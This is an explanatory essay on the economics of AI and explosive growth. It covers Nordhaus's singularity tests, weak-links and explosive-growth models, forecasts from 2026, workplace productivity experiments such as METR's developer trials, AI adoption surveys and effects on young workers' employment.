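Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25, and machines that become 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth starts at an ordinary rate, speeds up gradually, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

Growth explodes because the economy produces the machines it uses. As machines replace labour, a growing share of income goes to their owners, until output is nearly proportional to the stock of machines. The economy then uses part of its output to buy more machines, each better than the last. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages still rise, by 200 per cent a year in year 80. If machines improve more slowly, the same thing happens much later.

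Nordhaus also looked at what consumers buy. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol argued that productivity can rise quickly in some industries while hardly improving in others, such as live music. A string quartet still needs four players, whose pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive. If people keep buying them anyway, spending shifts towards the industries that improve slowly, which slows the growth of the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Industries that improve quickly can also shrink as a share of output. Agriculture once made up about half of American output, but after enormous gains in productivity it makes up a couple of per cent.

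The process can also run in reverse if consumers respond strongly to falling prices. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of spending on the two kinds of goods changes each year by

(σ − 1) × (difference in productivity growth)

where σ now describes how readily consumers swap one kind for the other. With σ = 1.25 and computers improving 10 percentage points faster than everything else, the ratio rises 2.5 per cent a year. Computers' share of spending would go from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in a decade, which is almost exactly what happened after 2000. Even so, growth could approach only the rate of the fastest industry and never exceed it.

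Across 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, those with falling relative prices tended to lose share, as Baumol expected. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. From 1990 to 2013, such categories tended to gain share instead, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

### Six tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus then asked what national accounts would show if his growth explosion were approaching. For this purpose he defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. The table lists the tests in his January 2017 draft, which all use American data.

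| What should happen | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one | 1.08 for 1948–2014, or 0.66 if the estimate allows for a trend in technology | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, with 80 per cent reached around 2100 |
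| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.2 per cent a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | From 4.6 per cent in 1960 to 10.1 per cent in 2012 | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry, revealing gains that statistics miss | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

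Information capital here means computers, communications and similar equipment, plus software, research and other intellectual property. The 80 per cent threshold comes from the simulation, in which growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 per cent. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near" and that reaching it would take on the order of a century on these trends.

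Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021. The list of tests changed between versions. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post that links to the published article, leaves out the elasticity and mismeasurement tests and includes two others, falling prices for capital goods and accelerating wages. American data fail both. The wage figures are in an appendix to the 2017 draft, which shows growth in private business pay slowing from 2.6 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.5 per cent in 2000–13. The same two tests pass on both lists.

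These tests cover one model. In the Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson accepted that the data contradicted most of the model's predictions, but noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible. He asked readers for a simple one that fitted the data better.

### The tests with newer figures

Some of Nordhaus's tests can be repeated with newer data. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of American business income rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent in about 2120, twenty years later than Nordhaus calculated for the whole economy. Recent estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour range from 0.3 to 0.7, which is less favourable to a singularity than his ambiguous result.

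American output per hour grew by more than 2 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, up from about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. That is still close to the average since the late 1940s and below the pace of 1995 to 2004. Official forecasters don't expect a break from trend either. *AI's phony war?*, published by Faster, Please!, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project economic growth under 2 per cent a year for the next decade.

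The evidence on information capital is mixed. Computers' share of business income rose to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though companies own far more computing power. But the AI boom is large enough to show up in the capital stock. If companies keep spending $475 billion a year on servers that last six years, and the average server is half worn out, the stock will be worth about $1.4 trillion. If American private fixed assets are worth around $75 trillion, that adds almost 2 percentage points to information capital's share, compared with a rise of 5.5 points in the 52 years to 2012. This is the only test on which the past few years look clearly different, and information capital would still be far below 80 per cent of the total.

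### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, explain why large-scale automation might raise growth only slowly. They divide production into tasks, within which a machine can completely replace a worker. But doing more of one task is a poor substitute for another, so no amount of software makes up for a missing electrician. They call such tasks weak links because output depends most on whichever is scarcest.

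Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that estimates for capital and labour set an upper limit on it, since those also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

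| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 per cent of the economy | 1 per cent more output | 2 per cent more | 6 per cent more |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 19 per cent more | 50 per cent more | 3.4 times as much |
| 95 per cent of the economy | 3.6 times as much | 20 times as much | 8,000 times as much |

The middle row is their rough stand-in for everything a person can do remotely with a computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also uses the software example. It adds that AI creates no new land or natural resources and that organisations and politics adapt slowly.

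The bottom row gives sceptics less support, because output can be very large even when weak links keep it finite. A twentyfold increase over twenty years is growth of 16 per cent a year.

In a fuller version of the model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. However, the second scenario has the economy growing at 4.2 per cent a year from its start in 2020, about twice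 the actual rate.

The slow result is close to a tipping point. Let Φ stand for the strength of the loop from output through research and automation back to output, and n for population growth. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, income per person eventually grows at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

With n at 1 per cent, a Φ of 0.90 gives growth of 9 per cent a year, and a Φ of 0.95 gives 19 per cent. If Φ is 1 or above, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario has a Φ of 0.95, and its growth stays modest this century only because the economy takes so long to approach its final growth rate.

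The data behind Φ are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated since 1950, a step they call "heroic". According to its answers, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If the true pace of automation was half what those answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

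The paper is a draft, and its numbers are still changing. The abstract quoted in February in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gave the minimum gap across industries as 5 points, but the March draft gives 3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13 per cent growth by 2040 for the fast scenario, but expects earlier automation to raise growth to at least 30 per cent. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their beliefs about weak links.

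Slow growth would not rule out disruption, because AI could disrupt a society's security without first making it much richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. His example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system.

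### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In May 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He relied on Hulten's theorem, under which the economy-wide gain equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks (梁, 2026, *谁想体验一把集体失业？*).

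Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks, and expected firms to find it profitable within a decade for a little under a quarter of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He estimated the cost saving on these tasks at 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. US productivity has grown by 1 to 1.5 per cent a year in recent decades.

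Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Daron Acemoglu's empirical assumptions and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, ten times his figure. According to the Hindustan Times article *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, objects that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes AI won't do new things. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises him for dismissing improvements to work that machines already do. Electricity, machine tools and cheap steel mostly improved processes that were already mechanical, and American growth in that period was exceptionally fast.

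The inputs are also out of date. They came from studies of 2023 models, and the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has since risen from minutes to many hours. Even if AI affected half of all tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, Hulten's theorem would give a 15 per cent gain, or 1.4 per cent a year for a decade. That would double productivity growth without coming near a singularity. However, the theorem is accurate only for small changes, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that replaces most labour.

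In October 2026, Acemoglu granted that AI models have impressive capabilities but suggested that developers may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence (Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

### Models in which growth explodes

Forecasters who expect explosive growth mostly assume that AI can replace people in all or nearly all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found that a wide range of standard growth models predict explosive growth under this assumption. Their central argument is that an economy can turn output into more machines but can't quickly turn it into more people, so labour limits growth. If machines can do everything people do, buying machines is the same as adding workers, and labour no longer limits growth.

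Nordhaus's formula shows how this works. In a fully automated economy,

growth = h + s × (Y/K) − δ

where h is the yearly improvement in machines, s the share of output invested, Y/K the output from each dollar of capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year (an addition to his version). Take s = 20 per cent, δ = 5 per cent and Y/K = 0.4, which are ordinary values. If machines don't improve, growth is only 3 per cent a year, so replacing all labour isn't enough by itself. If they improve by 10 per cent a year, growth starts at 13 per cent. But Y/K also doubles about every seven years, so growth rises to 21 per cent after seven years, 37 per cent after fourteen and 69 per cent after twenty-one.

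Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some work will stay with people, because of regulation or because customers prefer it. They consider this a weak argument against very fast growth, since the gains before reaching the limit set by that work would still be huge, as the bottom row of the weak-links table suggests. If near-complete automation arrives, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even.

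Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reaches a similar view using GATE, a model that connects AI investment, automation and output. Epoch considers Baumol effects "overrated" but advises only moderate confidence in explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

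The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these results rely on a simple model in which output is exactly proportional to capital. If doubling capital yields even slightly less than double the output, each further round of investment adds less. Under full automation, a second identical set of machines should produce as much as the first, but only if it has its own land, ore and power, which don't double along with the machines.

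Nordhaus was not very worried about physical limits. He calculated that the energy needed for a unit of computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s, and thought other resource needs could in theory shrink too. This is persuasive for computing, where early machines were extremely inefficient, but there is far less energy to save in smelting aluminium or heating a house.

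### The dispute in 2026

Published forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In September, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas challenged the highest forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They were responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30 per cent and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has gone further and advised people to expect the economy to double within a year at some point in the 2030s.

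Moll and Imas write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect it to raise economic output only after long and unpredictable delays. They call growth above 10 per cent in the next ten to fifteen years "extremely unlikely" and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable expectation. Even that would be roughly double the usual American rate. They note that Anthropic's own economic model produces double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario.

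Moll had bet on this a month earlier. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. At 2 per cent growth, such a rise takes about seven years. Because the rise is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms also exclude AI systems from the population.

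The bet breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth. Neither side necessarily believes that is the true probability, but the terms show that serious people who expect explosive growth would not accept even odds. A dollar may also be worth less to someone in a world that is suddenly much richer, which makes it harder to infer a probability from the stakes.

Other forecasters are closer to Moll. Researchers led by Ezra Karger asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 401 members of the public about economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4 per cent, even if progress was rapid. So most respondents doubted that even rapid improvement in AI would raise output very much.

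### Delays and errors in the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation economists call Solow's paradox. The paradox was eventually resolved when growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade. These gains came more than twenty years after the first microprocessor, in 1971, so the weak statistics of 1987 did not show that computers would never raise productivity. But growth rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a year and the gain faded after a decade, so it is not a precedent for explosive growth.

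Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation for such delays, which they call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology also has to retrain staff and redesign its work, and national accounts mostly don't count the results as investment. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production for a year to reorganise around AI. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although those workers are building something valuable. Later, when the new methods raise output, measured productivity growth overstates the true gain. The three economists estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 per cent higher if adjusted for unmeasured investment linked to computers.

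That is a substantial correction, but it accumulated over decades. As a rough guide to the present effect, if American firms spent about $801 billion on unmeasured reorganisation, as much as the five largest AI investors are spending on equipment and buildings in 2026, the statistics would omit roughly 2.5 per cent of national output. An omission of that size could hide a respectable improvement in productivity, but hardly growth of 10 or 20 per cent a year.

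Statistics can also miss gains to consumers. Nordhaus gives the example of a phone camera, which cost the manufacturer about $20 and replaced a separate camera costing $100 to $200. He valued the resulting boom in photographs at about $25 billion a year. But businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology, and when an airline gets more out of a computer than the statistics record, the gain appears in the airline's productivity. Nordhaus's sixth test looked for this pattern and did not find it.

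Nordhaus assumed that statisticians underestimated growth in consumer technology by 10 percentage points a year, which is surely an upper limit. Because consumer technology was about 2.5 per cent of output, he concluded that measured total productivity growth would be 0.025 points too low. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5 per cent of 10), a quarter of the productivity growth he measured for 2000–14. Mismeasurement may therefore matter ten times as much as he wrote, but it still can't raise growth from 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

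### Whether past data can exclude a later break

Nordhaus's data all come from a time when machines could do few of the tasks that require human judgment, a limitation he recognised. Cutting the number of pilots in an aeroplane from two to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes the ratio infinite. An elasticity estimated from the first change is a poor guide to the second, and replacing human intelligence with machines would be a change of the second kind.

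Growth forecasts also depend on how much history they consider. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy argues that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life while American growth stayed near 2 per cent a year for over a century. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. He explains both patterns by population. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, but AI workers could restore it. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on very rough estimates of ancient output and doesn't establish when AI workers will be good enough to restore the loop.

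Jones and Tonetti simulated two versions of their slow scenario. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes; in the other, a few tasks always need people and growth sinks towards 0.5 per cent a year. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so national accounts could not show during that time which one the economy was following. Their model also undermines one of Nordhaus's tests, because growth can explode while capital's share of income stays roughly constant.

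Steady growth up to now is therefore weak evidence against an explosion late in the century, though it is much better evidence against one that has already begun. The fast forecasts can soon be tested. The computer-industry scenario has growth above 6 per cent by 2030, so a few more years of ordinary growth in the national accounts would be enough to reject it.

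## Workplace experiments, surveys and labour data

Ordinary growth in the national accounts could mean either that AI does little for people at work, or that it helps them a lot but hasn't yet had much effect on the whole economy. Studies of workers can help distinguish these explanations, and one pair of experiments varied the amount of computation behind the AI model each person used.

### Professionals given models of different sizes

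The Yale economist Ali Merali ran both experiments. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated six short texts, the first without help. For the other five, Merali randomly assigned each translator one of thirteen language models or no model. Experienced translators graded the results, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

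Translators took ten minutes per text without AI and 31 per cent less time with it. Larger models helped more. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model cut slower translators' time by 21 per cent and faster translators' time by 5 per cent.

In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks included revising a financial report, assessing a supplier's contract and making slides. Access to any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent, and graders scored the work higher. The differences between models were much smaller.

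| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved by ten times the training computation | 12.3 per cent | about 6 per cent |
| Chance of a result this large if computation made no difference | 0.1 per cent | 31 per cent |

In the second experiment, people using models released a year later finished about 8 per cent faster. Merali attributes 56 per cent of that gain to computation, because the models' training computation grew about sixfold a year and each tenfold increase saves 6 per cent of the time, which gives a yearly saving of 4.8 per cent. He attributes the other 44 per cent to better algorithms.

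Computation's share of the yearly gain is very uncertain and could be anywhere from none to all of it. Sampling error alone could easily produce an effect of this size, and the plausible effect of ten times the computation ranges from about 6 per cent more time to 16 per cent less. The translation result is much more certain, but translation is unusually close to what language models do best.

Taken at face value, these results mean that a thousand times more computation would cut the time a task takes by 17 to 33 per cent. If that trend held over the billionfold increase in Kurzweil's calculation, a worker would be 1.7 to 3.3 times as fast. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, because the experiments measured people using AI, and a good enough model would do the whole task without them.

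For the analytical tasks, Merali had graders mark what the models produced on their own. The models' grades rose by half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in computation, and the best models scored above 6. People working alone averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, so they improved on weak models' work but made strong models' work worse.

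A critic of the forecasts can fairly say that most of the added capability was lost before it reached the finished work. But an employer could get the full gain by removing the person from the task. That is easier with a self-contained 26-minute exercise than with a job where much of the necessary information is known only to colleagues. Newer models brought no clear improvement on tasks that required operating other software, but participants had only a basic chatbot, so this finding doesn't apply to current AI agents.

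Merali uses his results to forecast that American productivity will rise 20 per cent over a decade, which is too high by his own method. He multiplies a 175 per cent rise in workers' productivity by the share of work affected, but Hulten's theorem requires the cost saving instead of the productivity rise. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64 per cent less time for the same work, and using that figure lowers the forecast to about 7 per cent.

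### Developers who misjudged their own speed

AI tools have spread furthest in software development, so large gains should appear there early. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI for it.

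In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown applies to a narrow case. These developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict standards, and fewer than half had used the main AI editor before. The uncertainty range for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened matters more, because so much other evidence on AI and productivity comes from self-reports.

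METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

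A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the tasks it helps with. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 30 per cent of a developer's work and does not affect the rest, saving 15 per cent overall. If developers withhold two-thirds of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of only 6 per cent. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a commentator reanalysed the data and got about 20 per cent with assumptions chosen to favour AI, compared with 6 per cent overall.

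The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that he had also withheld important or daunting tasks.

METR then tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two figures differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate how long seven of its staff would have taken to do their AI-assisted tasks without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, and METR regards these estimates as a soft upper limit on the true benefit.

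### A company that doubled its output of code

Company records avoid both problems, since nobody has to give up AI or judge their own speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of merged pull requests. These are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and the company accepts.

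Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of the rise came from changes that also affected developers who didn't use AI. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimate that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46.

The estimated gain depends on the method. The basic analysis gives an average gain of 42 per cent after a developer starts using AI. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these two methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time, which is plausible because nearly everyone's use rose steeply in early 2026. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limits on what developers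 could spend on it.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not double the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The direct cost was low. Spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer per month, which would buy about seven hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour.

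The extra code had to go through review, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, but many kinds of defect do not lead to a reversal.

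Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, tracks 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that bugs per developer, review time and incidents per pull request in the Faros data are all growing several times faster than individual output.

### From lines of code to software people use

A well-reviewed pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected later stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: code autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

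| Measure | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Lines of code rose 17-fold, commits by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The figure for lines overstates the gain, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same task. But releases also grew much less than commits, which fits the idea of weak links. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. At that value, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 26 per cent if coding is half of the job.

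Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply at Apple but barely at SourceForge, a site for open-source software. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience.

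The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if apps improved. Much commercial software also never appears in an app store. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, described below, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI. Demirer and colleagues' data exclude any gains those organisations made this way.

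Earlier AI coding tools also seem to have increased output by less than their use would suggest. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has increased quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

These studies all measured software development while people still did much of the checking and releasing. So far, most of the gain in writing code has not reached users. But at the company in He and colleagues' study, automated review went from rare to nearly universal in little more than a year. If AI also becomes good at the later stages, the measured elasticity will no longer apply, and output could jump.

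### How many firms use AI, and what they report

The US Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and a bank that used it to answer emails might reasonably have said no. The bureau then changed the wording to "any business function". According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the measured share of businesses using AI nearly doubled to 18 per cent. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump caused by the new wording, not by a surge in adoption.

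With the new wording, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37 per cent. Most firms are tiny, so counting workers gives a better idea of AI's reach. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, estimates that firms using AI employ 32 per cent of the workforce. Firms' plans have predicted their later use of AI fairly well. Early in 2025, about 9 per cent planned to be using AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched this, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

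The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put the share of firms using AI at 22 per cent in August 2026, four percentage points higher than eight months earlier. A logistic curve through those two figures reaches half of all firms around the end of 2029, but two data points can't establish a curve. A firm also counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or AI agents run the warehouse.

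McKinsey's survey measures the depth of AI use better but is less representative. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI. That is more than four times the Census figure, partly because over a third of the respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue.

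| Reported by McKinsey's respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations expanding their use of AI agents | 27 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Smaller organisations doing so | about 22 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Some effect of AI on the organisation's operating profit | about 37 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Expect AI to reduce the organisation's workforce in the next year | 32 per cent | 39 per cent |

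Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. METR's first trial is a reason to discount the self-reported productivity gains. The unchanged share does not rule out a growing effect on profit, since organisations that already benefited may have benefited more. Competition can also lead firms to pass gains on to customers through lower prices, which helps the economy without raising profits.

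The workforce forecasts overshot. About twice as many respondents expected cuts in 2025 as reported them a year later.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI has already affected employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, who used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations were unaffected. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to replace a task rather than assist with it. In an update a year later, they put employment among exposed young workers 19 per cent below that of their peers.

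They suggest that AI can replace what graduates learn from books more easily than what experienced workers learn on the job. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard found a related pattern in 2025. After American firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell relative to that of other firms, mainly because they hired fewer people, while senior employment kept growing.

Other research has found little or no effect on the labour market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it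 had when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

Sceptics also point to events in 2022 that would have hurt the same young people. Interest rates rose sharply, technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree, and a change in American tax law made it more expensive to employ software developers. The Stanford economists answered part of this by comparing workers of different ages within the same firm and leaving out technology companies, and the gap remained. The gap also grew between the two reports, which is hard to explain by the 2022 shocks because their effects should have faded. But young workers usually suffer first when hiring slows for any reason, and payroll records can't show why a firm didn't hire someone.

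The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the affected group is small. If people aged 22 to 25 make up about 8 per cent of workers, and a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs, a 19 per cent shortfall equals about 0.3 per cent of total employment. That would be hard to detect in a study of the whole labour market, and many of the people affected will have found other work. The Stanford update is titled "No Widespread Displacement". Losing the usual first job matters a great deal to those graduates and may leave firms short of experienced staff in ten years, but it is far from a transformation of work across society.

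### How fast organisations can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will be slow. They distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working. Better models speed up only part of this process. In medicine and other fields where errors have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further.

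The critics' main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how American factories had run on one large steam engine, which turned an overhead shaft connected by belts to each machine. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Many early buyers replaced the steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's stations opened.

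Research cited by He and colleagues found that office computers also brought gains only where companies reorganised work, trained staff and let employees make more decisions. In McKinsey's survey, the 6 per cent of respondents with the largest gains likewise came from organisations that had redesigned their work around AI. McKinsey sells advice on such redesign, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise it.

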